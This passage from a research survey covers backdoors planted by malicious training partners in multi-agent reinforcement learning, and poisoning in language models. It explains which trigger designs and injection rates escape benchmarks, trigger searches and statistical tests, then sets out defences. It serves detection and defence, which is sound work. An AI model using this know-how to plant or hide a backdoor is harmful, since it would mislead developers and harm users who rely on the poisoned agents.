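The assessor also needs something to compare the score with. A developer with a clean run might notice the fall in ordinary play that Liu and colleagues' attack caused in Pong at an injection rate of 3%. At lower rates, even a clean run would not have helped much:

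| Injection rate | Triggers that worked | Return without triggers | Return with triggers in 30% of play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | – | 18.9 | 19.4 |
| 1% | 33.4% | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 2% | 34.7% | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| 3% | 34.4% | 15.3 | 9.4 |

The backdoor worked about as well at 1% as at 3%, but at 1% the victim's ordinary return was only 0.1 below that of a clean victim. An attacker who could predict this would have little reason to go above 1%. Some of the drop at 3% may be chance, because the victim's return during training was higher at 4% than at 3%. These figures come from one game and one kind of learner, but they show that a backdoor can have little effect on the victim's ordinary return.

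### How often a test partner plays the trigger

Whether a test reveals a backdoor depends largely on how often the test partners happen to play the trigger. For four no-ops in a row, this is easy to work out. If a partner idles with probability q at each step, independently of its other steps, the chance of four no-ops starting at any given step is q⁴. Over a million time steps, the expected number of triggers is:

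| Test partner | Expected triggers in a million steps |
| --- | --- |
| Idles 1% of the time, independently at each step | 0.01 |
| Picks uniformly among 18 actions, as in Boxing | About 9.5 |
| Picks uniformly among six actions, as in Pong | About 770 |
| Idles 1% of the time, always for ten steps at a stretch | About 7,000 |

(The table counts every starting step, so five no-ops in a row count as two triggers.)

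A competent partner that idles only at isolated moments would probably never play the trigger. The assessor would need 100 million steps to expect to see it once. A much weaker partner that moves at random in Pong plays it hundreds of times. The overall rate of idling isn't enough to predict how often a partner plays the trigger. The partner in the last row idles just as rarely as one that idles at isolated moments, but it does so in long stretches and plays the trigger most often.

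Random partners are not a general solution. With an eight-step trigger, which Liu and colleagues also tried, the expected number of triggers from a random Pong partner falls from 770 to 0.6. Even 770 triggers could go unnoticed. If a third of them work and each produces four bad moves, the bad moves make up about 0.1% of the victim's play, and a partner that moves at random is unlikely to exploit them. The assessor would have to check what the victim does just after four no-ops, which requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

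### What benchmarks with held-out partners measure

Several benchmarks test agents with a held-out partner population, a set of frozen agents that played no part in the tested agents' training. The best known is Melting Pot, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*. Their example is a company that makes self-driving cars and doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with unfamiliar drivers in either case.

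Each Melting Pot test combines a game, called the substrate, with a background population of frozen bots. Developers may train on the game as much as they like but never with the bots. For the test, they fill some of the player slots with their own agents, the focal population, and the bots fill the rest. The main score is the focal players' average return. No agent learns during the test. Leibo and colleagues say the bots reduce the game to a smaller one for the focal players, by the same averaging that gives a learner its effective environment.

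Melting Pot was created because agents trained together can become good at playing only with one another. Its first version had more than 80 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes the second version, which has more than 250 across more than 50 games.

An assessor could run these tests on a suspected victim, but the results would depend heavily on the mix of players. In the game from the previous section, five learners had all learned to go right, while normal players go left. In Melting Pot's resident mode, where focal players are the majority, the five damaged learners each earn 1 instead of 7 when they play with one normal peer. In visitor mode, where the bots are the majority, a single damaged learner among five normal players earns −7. The damage looks more than twice as large because no other damaged learners are there to reward it for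 going right.

Leibo and colleagues also include tests in which every player is a copy of the same agent. These might expose Liu and colleagues' backdoor in Surround, where the trigger and the response were both four no-ops. A victim that idled for four steps could trigger its copy, whose response could then trigger the victim. No one seems to have published a test of this.

A secondary measure in Melting Pot, the average return of the background bots, looks more useful for testing an attacker. Agapiou and colleagues suggest it as a sign of how trained agents might affect humans. But the bots' policies never change, so it measures only direct harm, and an agent that would have ruined the bots' learning if they were still learning can get a perfect score.

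Frozen partners can still react to events within a game. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023), agents play games of 1,000 rounds against each of 43 programs, most of them from competitions held around 2000. Many of the programs use their opponent's past moves to try to predict the next one. An agent could mislead these programs for the rest of a game, but they start the next game with no memory of the last.

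The benchmark combines an agent's average winnings with its exploitability, meaning how much it loses to the opponent that is worst for it. Exploitability is closer to what an assessor needs, but testing against a fixed population of opponents reveals only part of the weakness. Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately. On average, the most damaging existing opponent won about 316 points per game, while the best newly trained one won about 420.

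Zero-shot coordination tests, the cooperative version, require an agent to work with a partner it has never encountered, without further training. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) explains that this is hard because agents may fail to cooperate even with agents that learned by the same algorithm from a different random seed. The usual test, cross-play, therefore pairs agents from separate training runs, and a harder version pairs agents that learned by different algorithms.

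Cross-play can miss the damage if every run used the same malicious partner. For example, two Navigation victims that had both learned to go right would match each other at every step and get an excellent score.

Recent tests are mostly small. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses 12 held-out partners and 120 episodes per evaluation in its two cooking games, and three official bots with 100 episodes each in a Melting Pot game. These numbers are reasonable for comparing how well agents cooperate, but far too small for finding a rare trigger. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also pairs its agents with real people, counting collisions and asking participants how smoothly the agent worked with them. People might be better than most artificial partners at exposing a no-op trigger, because they tend to pause for several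 steps at a time.

*PopGen* (Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with scripted partners that have distinct styles of play. It reports the score with the worst partner as well as the average, which makes a failure with one partner harder to miss. But agents trained against a population of self-play partners scored zero with their worst partner in two of the four games, although nobody had attacked them. A complete failure with one partner is therefore weak evidence of poisoning.

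More diverse partners would improve these tests, but the usual ideas of diversity don't guarantee that any partner will play the trigger. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) measures diversity by expected action variation, roughly the chance that two agents from the population act differently in the same state. Five Pong partners that each repeat a different action, none of them the no-op, would get the maximum score of 1 and never play the trigger. Teiletche and colleagues have a language model invent styles of play for their training partners and grade the styles partly on whether a real player might play that way. An assessor who chose test partners like this would tend to leave out the odd behaviour that makes a good trigger.

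### Whether a backdoor can be undetectable

Some researchers make a stronger claim, that no practical test could find a well-made backdoor. The claim rests largely on *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate program but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

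One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which are produced with a secret key and checked with a public key. The company adds a check to the program that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the program changes its decision. The bank can test as many applications as it likes, but without forging a signature it can't find one on which the altered program differs from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers only a bank that can query the program but not read its code, since someone who read the code might notice the check.

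A second construction withstands even a full inspection of the weights and training data. It works for certain simple networks with one hidden layer, whose random weights stay fixed while the output layer learns. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing the hidden layer's weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling this distribution from the normal one would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers assume are hard. A version for another type of network relies on the assumed difficulty of finding a faint pattern among a few variables in noisy data.

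In both constructions, the attacker trains the model. A malicious training partner can't add a signature check to the victim's network or choose its random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably not be undetectable in their sense. Liu and colleagues cite that paper when describing backdoors as nearly undetectable until someone activates them, but the proofs don't cover an attacker that can only act in the environment.

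There is also some evidence that poisoning can't hide a backdoor this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If the rule enters the model only through the labels on poisoned examples, the model has learned it from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. So if a rule is too hard for the defender to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either.

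Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under a simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacked models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93%. Under a harder rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

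The proof doesn't directly apply to a malicious peer, which influences the victim's observations and rewards rather than labels. It also assumes that the defender has examples of triggers, but an assessor usually has none. Still, a peer faces a similar limit, because the victim must learn to recognise the trigger from experience. The assessor's main problem is therefore more likely to be finding the trigger than breaking cryptography.

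### When a test after training does work

Ordinary tests work well when the damage affects ordinary play. One game with a partner that goes left is enough to reveal the damage to the Navigation victim.

A known trigger also makes testing easy. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, even the least reliable backdoor responded to about 31% of triggers. An assessor who played that trigger 20 times would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing no response. False alarms should also be rare. In Surround, one victim gave the target response 83.2% of the time after a trigger but 0.7% of the time against a normal opponent.

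If the trigger is unknown, the assessor can search for it with a scripted partner. Pong has 1,296 possible sequences of four actions. Playing each one 100 times and watching the victim for four steps afterwards takes just over a million steps. In about the same number of steps, the partner that idled 1% of the time had a 1% chance of playing the trigger once. The scripted partner plays the trigger 100 times, and about a third of those attempts should work.

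The search grows steeply with the number of actions and the length of the trigger. It would take about 84 million steps in Boxing, and about two billion in Pong if the trigger had eight steps. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) points out that the assessor doesn't know the trigger's length in advance, which makes the search even larger. A trigger may also work only in certain positions, and the assessor has to recognise a harmful response without knowing what it looks like. Search tools such as the one by Chen and colleagues shorten the search by concentrating on sequences that lower the victim's reward, but they can still miss a rare trigger.

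## Measuring the damage by training fresh learners

A trigger search examines a victim that has already finished training. An assessor who still has the suspect agent can run a controlled experiment instead, by letting the suspect train new learners. There seems to be no established protocol for this, so the following experiment combines parts of several published designs:

1. Pick a reference agent that can fill the suspect's role in the environment and gives no cause for suspicion.
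2. Train one group of fresh learners with the suspect and another with the reference agent, keeping everything else the same.
3. Freeze every learner.
4. Have each learner play the same frozen test partners.
5. Compare the two groups' average returns.

harm = mean return of learners trained with the reference agent − mean return of learners trained with the suspect

In Navigation without the bonuses, the harm is 50 − (−50) = 100. A negative result means the suspect was the better training partner.

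### What others have measured

Khan and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this design. After training Shaper, they fixed its parameters and paired it with new naive learners, using 100 random seeds. They did the same with a control, a naive agent that had already trained against another naive agent. The table gives the new learner's average return per episode in the Coin Game and the grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the Coin Game, a player earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

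| Learner's partner | Coin Game | Prisoner's dilemma on a grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shaper | −3.35 | 21.49 |
| Pre-trained naive agent | −0.30 | 6.96 |
| Naive agent that starts from scratch too | 0.26 | 5.56 |

Compared with the pre-trained control, Shaper lowered the learner's return by about 3 points per episode in the Coin Game and raised it by about 14.5 in the prisoner's dilemma. But Khan and colleagues recorded these returns while the learners were still playing with Shaper, so the figures combine Shaper's direct effect on the learners with the effect of what they had learned from playing with it. Only a test with other partners can separate the two.

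*Adversarial Cheap Talk* uses a smaller version of the same design, training ten fresh victims per task against one finished adversary. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) considers a contest in which people submit learning agents to play one another. Each agent's score is its own average payoff over the first 1,000 learning steps, whereas someone measuring damage would want the partner's payoff.

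Research on side effects measures harm to other agents, but usually not harm to their learning. In *Be Considerate* (2021), an agent receives a fraction of the reward it believes others have earned. This discourages it from carrying a tool around all day when someone else needs it, for example. The other agents follow fixed policies, so the measure leaves out anything they might learn.

### Choosing the agents

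The best reference agent is the suspect's own default policy, if the assessor has a trustworthy copy. Otherwise, the reference agent should be about as strong as the suspect, because a stronger opponent can slow a beginner's learning even if it wasn't designed to.

One reference agent may not be enough, because any two agents probably teach slightly different things, and with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Several reference agents would show how much harmless agents differ from one another. If the suspect is no different from 19 reference agents, it has only a 1 in 20 chance of producing the worst learners. Few assessors could train 20 groups of learners, one for each agent, but even four or five groups would give some idea of whether the harm is unusual.

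The learners should use the real victim's algorithm and network, because the same attack can affect two learners very differently. In Boxing, a PPO victim with an LSTM responded to 91.3% of the triggers for Liu and colleagues' backdoor, while one with a CNN responded to only 35.0%. If the developer saved a copy of the victim from just before the suspect joined the run, every learner can start from that copy. This takes less compute and matches the original run more closely, but the result applies only to that starting point.

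Some learners, like Weis and colleagues' agents, keep adapting during a game even when their weights are frozen. The assessor should clear a learner's memory before pairing it with each new test partner, so that the test measures only the effects of training on its weights.

The test partners should resemble the ones the learner will meet in use, and none should come from the suspect's supplier. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) replays trained agents for 500 episodes with learning switched off, then has random agents face the same trained opponents. This extra control is useful because it helps avoid mistaking the opponents' weakness or skill for the agents' own. The random agent's score also helps an assessor judge how serious a drop in score is. A drop of 3.6 points is fairly small if random play scores 40 points lower, but serious if it scores only five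 points lower.

Neither the suspect nor the reference agent should be a test partner, because each group of learners has already practised with one of them. Suppose the suspect is one of ten test partners in Navigation and the other nine are ordinary. Learners trained with the suspect average −40 and those trained with the reference agent average 40, so the harm looks like 80 instead of 100. A separate test with the suspect is still useful, because the suspect may trigger a response in the learners it trained that it can't trigger in the others.

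### How many runs each group needs

Two groups of training runs can differ by luck alone. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large when there is no real one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes a similar split of ten runs with identical settings, which gave p = 0.0016.

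Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, gives the standard formula for choosing the number of runs:

runs per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / drop²

SD is the standard deviation of the return across training runs. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of the stated size.

Take the drop of 3.6 points in Pong that Liu and colleagues' attack caused without any trigger. They don't report how much that return varies between runs, so assume a standard deviation of 3. The formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 9 / 12.96 = 10.9, or 11 runs per group and 22 in total. A t-test, which allows for having to estimate the standard deviation from the same runs, needs 12 per group. Other assumptions change the answer a lot:

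| Standard deviation across runs | Runs per group for a drop of 3.6 | Runs per group for a drop of 1.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 3 | 11 |
| 3 | 11 | 44 |
| 6 | 44 | 175 |

The standard deviation must be the one across training runs. As Verma points out, variation between test questions or between checkpoints of a single run does not measure how much results differ between runs. Playing 1,000 test games with each of 11 learners gives a precise score for each learner, but the sample size is still 11.

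An assessor can estimate the standard deviation from a pilot, but small pilots tend to underestimate it. Colas and colleagues show how a pilot of five runs could lead someone to choose seven runs per group when they need 17. They recommend running a pilot of at least 20 runs, then using more runs than the formula gives. Twenty runs is more than a whole group in the Pong example, but the assessor can train the pilot learners with the reference agent and keep them as the reference group. By the same calculation, eight runs with the suspect would then be enough.

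More than eight runs would be safer. An attack may work in some runs and fail in others, which would make returns more variable in the suspect's group. Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two groups have equal variance.

Using the same random seeds in both groups can reduce the number of runs needed. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) compared two versions of a simulated economy on 22 shared seeds. Results from the same seed had correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 between the versions. For one measure of inequality, comparing results seed by seed gave a 95% interval for the difference of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the runs as unrelated widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

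How much pairing reduces the number of runs depends on the correlation between paired results. In the Pong example, a correlation of 0.5 would cut the requirement from 11 runs per group to about six pairs, while a correlation of zero would give no reduction. Sharma's two versions differed by a single policy instrument, but swapping a learner's opponent changes its experience from the first game, so the correlation could be much lower. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds to measure how much the per-seed differences vary. Until the assessor has done that, it is safer to plan for no reduction.

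For learners as small as those in *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, 22 runs take very little compute. The same number of KataGo runs would take about 330,000 GPU-days. For a learner that large, the assessor would have to use shorter runs or smaller networks, which the suspect might not affect in the same way.

### Harm that the final score leaves out

The final test can miss a long delay in learning. To measure this delay, the assessor can pause training at regular intervals, test a frozen copy of each learner with the common partners, and average the gap in return between the groups over the whole run. This average is the return lost during training. The learners' own training rewards, which *Adversarial Cheap Talk* uses, are a safe substitute for these test results only if the suspect can't affect rewards. In Navigation, those rewards would show no loss at all.

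The assessor can also measure how long the damage lasts. After the final test, the assessor replaces the suspect with the reference agent and resumes training both groups, pausing to test as before. The recovery time is how long the suspect's learners take to come within a set margin of the reference group. The assessor should choose the margin and a deadline in advance, and report how many learners miss the deadline. Some may never recover, like the five learners who had all learned to go right and kept one another doing so.

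A backdoor can remain even when the victim's return is normal. Liu and colleagues retrained a backdoored victim in Surround for 128,000 steps with normal players. Its return without the trigger was close to normal throughout, but 69.5% of triggers still worked after retraining, down from 83.2% before.

The worst loss a newly trained opponent can inflict is a better measure of hidden damage. The assessor trains a new opponent against each frozen learner, using the same compute budget for each, and compares the average losses of the poisoned and clean learners. The clean learners provide a necessary baseline because they have weaknesses too, as the attacks on KataGo showed.

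Liu and colleagues' results in Pong suggest that the damage is much easier to detect when the opponent uses the trigger. At an injection rate of 1%, the victim's ordinary return was only 0.1 below a clean victim's. With a standard deviation of 3, detecting that gap would take about 14,000 runs per group. When the opponent spent 30% of play on the trigger, the gap was 7.5, and detecting it would take only three runs per group.

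That opponent started with the trigger, and a network trained for 100,000 steps determined when to play it. An opponent that starts from scratch has to discover the trigger, and it could miss a long one or play one without learning to exploit the response. The worst loss it finds is therefore a lower bound on the possible damage. This measure also takes a lot of training, because 22 learners need 22 new opponents.

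### False alarms

A strong opponent can leave a beginner with little reward without manipulating it, as competent agents did in the Coin Game. The usual sign is that the learner barely improves from the start. Khan and colleagues checked for this by comparing how many coins each learner collected with the counts for learners trained beside a stationary agent. Showing each agent the grid with itself always at the centre solved the problem, and learners then collected about as many coins as their competent opponents.

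The pre-trained control guards against the same mistake, because it plays competently without trying to shape other agents. When Khan and colleagues extended the Coin Game to 5,000 episodes, the learner's return with the control rose from −0.30 to 0.26, while its return with Shaper fell from −3.35 to −4.84. If the learner had merely been slow to start, it should have improved with Shaper too.

If the first reference agent turns out to be weaker than the suspect, the assessor needs another group of 11 runs with a stronger one to rule out starvation. The assessor can match the new agent's strength to the suspect's by having both play the same frozen opponents. Starvation by a strong opponent does leave a learner worse off, so the experiment can measure real harm that isn't evidence of manipulation.

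Differences between opponents other than strength can also be innocent. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026) tested several ways of choosing opponents for a language model that was improving game-playing policies. The method affected how good the policies became. Letting the model choose its own opponents worked well, and so did moving it gradually up the rankings.

The two groups may also settle in different equilibria by chance. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) trained ordinary learners on the stag hunt from 100 seeds, and 27% of the runs ended in cooperation. At that rate, two groups of 11 runs would differ by three or more cooperative runs about 23% of the time.

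This shows up as separate clusters of final returns, which an average can hide. In a cooking game, Shcherbinin and colleagues found that the method with the highest mean return, 4.77 over 25 seeds, had a median of zero. One seed reached 117, which accounts for almost all of the mean. An assessor should therefore plot every run and compare how often each group ends up in each cluster.

Comparing those shares can take far more runs than comparing means. In the stag hunt, a method that takes other agents' learning into account raised the share of cooperative runs from 27% to 42%. Detecting a change of that size would take about 150 runs per group. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the share rose from 8% to 37%, a change that would take about 29 runs per group to detect. A suspect that pushes more learners into a bad equilibrium does harm, even if each learner is responding sensibly to the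 others.

Every extra measure also adds a chance of a false alarm. With four independent measures tested at 5% each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold in such cases. Dividing the 5% threshold by four raises the number of runs needed per group in the Pong example from 11 to 16.

### Missed attacks

The suspect may behave differently in the experiment than it did in the original run. For example, it might attack only at a certain stage of training or in a particular version of the environment. The assessor can check for this only if the developer kept the original logs. The check takes little compute and involves comparing the suspect's actions in similar states across the two runs. Using the original environment and the full length of training makes a difference less likely, but it rules out shorter runs, which take less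 compute.

An assessor can also disable an attack by accident if they reset the suspect's memory too often. Khan and colleagues wiped Shaper's memory between episodes to test its importance. In matching pennies with two rounds per episode, Shaper's average winnings fell from 0.5 to zero. With 100 rounds per episode, it still won 0.5 because it could learn enough about its partner within one episode. A suspect should therefore keep its memory for as long as it did in the original run. If it was still learning during that run, the assessor should restore its starting parameters and let it learn again.

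If the trigger never occurs in the tests, the two groups may look the same, and the scores would not show that harm was missed. Training new opponents and searching for triggers reduce this risk but don't remove it. A finding of no harm should therefore always be reported with the smallest harm that the experiment was likely to detect. In the Pong example, 11 runs per group would detect a drop of 1.8 points only about a quarter of the time.

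A suspect may also be harmless on its own. *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024) studies agents that cause little or no damage separately but cause damage through their joint actions. If the original run had several untrusted partners, the assessor should first compare learners trained with all of them against learners trained with none, which takes only two groups. Finding out which partners are responsible can take many more groups. Four untrusted partners give 16 combinations, and testing them all at 11 runs each would take 176 runs.

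## Protecting and repairing learners

A malicious partner is easiest to stop before training, when the developer can leave it out. Developers who train partners in-house don't have to trust an outside supplier. Those who download a partner can choose to load only its weights, which excludes the supply-chain attack's mode-switching code. Liu and colleagues cite audits that found exploitable security vulnerabilities in more than 40% of externally sourced models. But a security scan wouldn't show how an agent plays, so a partner that passes one could still teach the learner a backdoor.

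The developer should also remove any input that someone else controls and the task doesn't need. This stops cheap talk completely, because the messages contain nothing the learner doesn't already know. The input has to be removed before training. In the invented example with messages of 3 and −3, cutting the channel afterwards would lower the learner's estimate from 0.60 to 0.03.

Inputs that show what another player is doing are harder to remove without hurting performance. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner, the runner was no longer fooled by the adversarial blocker but lost far more often to a normal one.

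### Training with several partners

Varying a learner's partners works well against an attacker that wants the victim to play badly with everyone. In Navigation without the bonuses, a learner that can't tell its partners apart will still learn to go left if nine of its ten partners go left. To change that, the attacker would have to be its partner in more than half of the games.

A backdoor doesn't have to outweigh normal play in this way, because the victim responds differently only when the trigger appears. Liu and colleagues say their attack still works on victims trained against diverse opponents, but the two experiments they cite offer limited support. One is a fine-tuning test, and the other is Volleyball Pong, in which a victim faced one attacker while two normal players filled the remaining places. At an injection rate of 3%, 42.1% of triggers worked. When both players on the team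 facing the attacker were victims, the rates were 39.3% and 37.7%. With the same algorithm and network, the rate in ordinary Pong was 34.4%.

Two honest players in the same match didn't prevent the backdoor. But the attacker played in every match, and Liu and colleagues don't report a test in which the victim rotated through a pool of mostly honest partners.

Instead of downloading varied partners, a developer can train some to expose the learner's weaknesses. In cooperative games, this tends to produce partners that sabotage the game. Suppose the learner picks A or B and its partner picks C, D or E. Both earn 1 for A with C or B with D, and 0 for A with D or B with C. If the partner picks E, both lose 1. A partner rewarded for the learner's failures will always pick E, and the learner then learns nothing because it loses 1 whether it picks A or B.

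*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar game to motivate requiring the partner's policy to be a best response to at least one policy the learner could follow. This rules out E. The learner then does best by choosing A and B equally often, which earns it an average of 0.5 whatever mix of C and D the partner plays.

Rational Policy Gradient applies this restriction through opponent shaping. Each partner learns to maximise its own reward in separate games with a helper called a manipulator. The manipulator looks ahead through the partner's next updates, as LOLA does, and steers the partner towards policies that the learner handles badly. The developer discards the manipulators after training.

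In the cooking game Overcooked, an agent that scored 240 with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with a partner found by this method. The agent's strategy relied on both players moving around each other clockwise, and the partner went counterclockwise. Lauffer and colleagues also trained new agents on a game that rewards two players for collecting coins of the same colour. The table shows the agents' average rewards with three kinds of hostile partner. "Regret" is how much worse the agent does than another agent would with the same partner.

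| How the agent trained | Rational partner that minimises its reward | Rational partner that maximises its regret | Partner free to sabotage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.0 |
| With a rational partner minimising its reward | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.0 |
| With a rational partner maximising its regret | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.0 |

The training helped most against the partner that self-play had prepared the agent for least. It didn't help against a saboteur, and probably no training could, since a saboteur in this game can refuse to collect coins.

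Lauffer and colleagues didn't test whether their agents resist poisoning during training. Their method gives the learner no practice against a supply-chain attacker that loses on purpose after the victim obeys, because a rational opponent wouldn't do that. The method may be most useful here as a source of varied partners that the developer controls. The version that trains a diverse population takes about six times as long as ordinary training, and there is no proof that the partners it finds are always rational.

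### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that, in language models, more experience with honest partners strengthened what a malicious partner taught.

A copy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was instructed to answer only in German and then wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the training data also included 100,000 lists written without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name, the trained model answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time and never answered anyone else in German. Training on the original 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

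Their explanation is that the name and the task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German and mostly credits the task. The clean lists show the same task without any link to German, which leaves the name. They express this with a simple regression model:

strength of the backdoor = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists crediting the task and the trigger, respectively. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples give a strength of 0.03 on their own and 0.76 with 100,000 closely matched clean ones. If the clean data is unrelated, the strength stays at 0.03. This is consistent with the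 experiments, where replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German.

The effect also appeared in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Clarke and colleagues added a white patch to some digits and labelled them 7. With 500 of these, the network misclassified 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as 7. Adding 9,000 clean digits of the poisoned classes raised this to 60.5%.

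These results come from two small fine-tuned language models and an image classifier, not from game-playing agents that learn from reward. A malicious partner also plays normally most of the time, so it already supplies much of the contrast that the clean lists provided. Adding honest partners might therefore not strengthen its backdoor further. But there is little evidence that modest dilution weakens it. In Pong, cutting the injection rate from 3% to 1% left trigger success at about a third.

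If the original run included honest partners, the assessor should train some fresh learners with the same mix, because Clarke and colleagues' result suggests that a suspect could teach a backdoor only when those partners are present. The result also supports removing unnecessary inputs. When Clarke and colleagues deleted the names from every example, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. The equivalent in a game might be to hide each partner's name or colour from the learner.

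### Learning from partly corrupted experience

During training, the developer should log which partner produced each piece of experience, along with both players' actions and the random seed. A clean comparison run can show that something went wrong, but the developer needs the log to trace the problem to a partner. Saving a copy of the learner whenever a new partner joins also makes later repairs much easier.

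Records of this kind also allow corruption-robust learning, which aims to guarantee a good result even when part of the data is false. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) certifies how many poisoned trajectories (recorded episodes) a learner can tolerate when it trains on a fixed dataset. The basic idea is to divide the trajectories into groups, train a separate policy on each group and have the policies vote on every action. One poisoned trajectory can then change at most one vote. If 35 of 50 policies vote to go left and 15 right, nine poisoned trajectories can't change the result, because left would still win by 26 to 24.

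This guarantee depends on most trajectories being clean. A partner that corrupts 3% of a learner's experience can spread the corruption over every match, which poisons every trajectory. Grouping the experience by partner would help, since a malicious partner would then control only one vote. But the developer would need many independent partners, and each policy would have to learn to play well from experience with only one of them.

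Other guarantees assume a limit on the total corruption over a whole run. The MD-SCB algorithm from the Cournot market, for example, tolerates corruption only if the total grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If a partner corrupts a fixed 3% of every match, the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so a long enough run will exceed the limit.

All these methods also need a definition of uncorrupted experience. When an attacker in Navigation always goes right, the victim receives accurate rewards from a real game, so its data contains no errors to detect. The developer has to decide which partners represent normal play and treat departures from it as corruption.

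### Removing a trigger from what the agent sees

A developer may have only a finished agent and too little compute to retrain it. Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, leave such an agent unchanged and clean its observations instead:

1. Run the agent where nobody can show it a trigger, and record what it observes.
2. Find the main directions in which these observations vary. Together, they form the safe subspace.
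3. When the agent is in use, remove the part of each observation that lies outside the safe subspace.

If the trigger lies entirely outside that subspace, this removes it completely, and the agent acts as though it had never appeared.

Bharti and colleagues tested the cleaning method on two Atari games. In Boxing, the agent read 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger changed a byte that was always zero in normal play. The agent then walked up to its opponent and let itself be beaten. In Breakout, a small square on the screen made the agent stop moving. With enough clean samples, the method restored the normal score in both games. They used up to 24 samples in Boxing and up to 36,864 in Breakout, where each observation contains 28,224 numbers.

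They also proved a limit on how much return the cleaned agent can lose:

loss ≤ L/(1 − γ)² × √(variance outside the safe subspace) + ε

L measures how sharply the agent's action probabilities change with its observations. The first term is the loss from discarding real information, and ε is the error from estimating the subspace with limited data. The number of clean samples needed for a given ε grows with 1/(1 − γ)⁴, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 requires 10,000 times as many samples.

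The proof assumes that clean observations stay within a fixed distance of the safe subspace, that the agent's policy changes smoothly, and that the trigger lies outside the safe subspace without making observations too large on average.

Using a legal action as the trigger violates the assumption about where the trigger lies. Suppose an observation includes the opponent's position in two successive frames, and the clean recording contains the pairs (3, 4) and (6, 5). Linear combinations of these pairs can produce any pair of numbers, so the safe subspace also contains (5, 5), which represents an opponent standing still. Cleaning would leave that trigger untouched even if the opponent had never stood still in the recording. An opponent's move also changes the game itself, whereas the theorem covers triggers that change only what the agent sees.

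Bharti and colleagues acknowledge that triggers made of opponent actions are a different problem. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026), a defence for agents that manage mobile networks, makes the same assumption about where triggers lie, so it does not address these triggers either.

### Searching for a trigger in the opponent's moves

*PolicyCleanse*, by Guo and colleagues, looks for triggers among legal actions. It trains a search agent against the frozen victim:

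1. The search agent makes a series of moves, 10 steps long in games between humanoid robots and 40 in a race between four-legged ones.
2. It then stands still for 50 steps while the defender adds up the victim's reward.
3. If the victim falls over, or its reward is abnormally low in the four-legged race, the search agent earns a large reward. Otherwise it receives a penalty.
4. The search agent learns which moves make the victim fail. The defender repeats the whole search from different random starting conditions.

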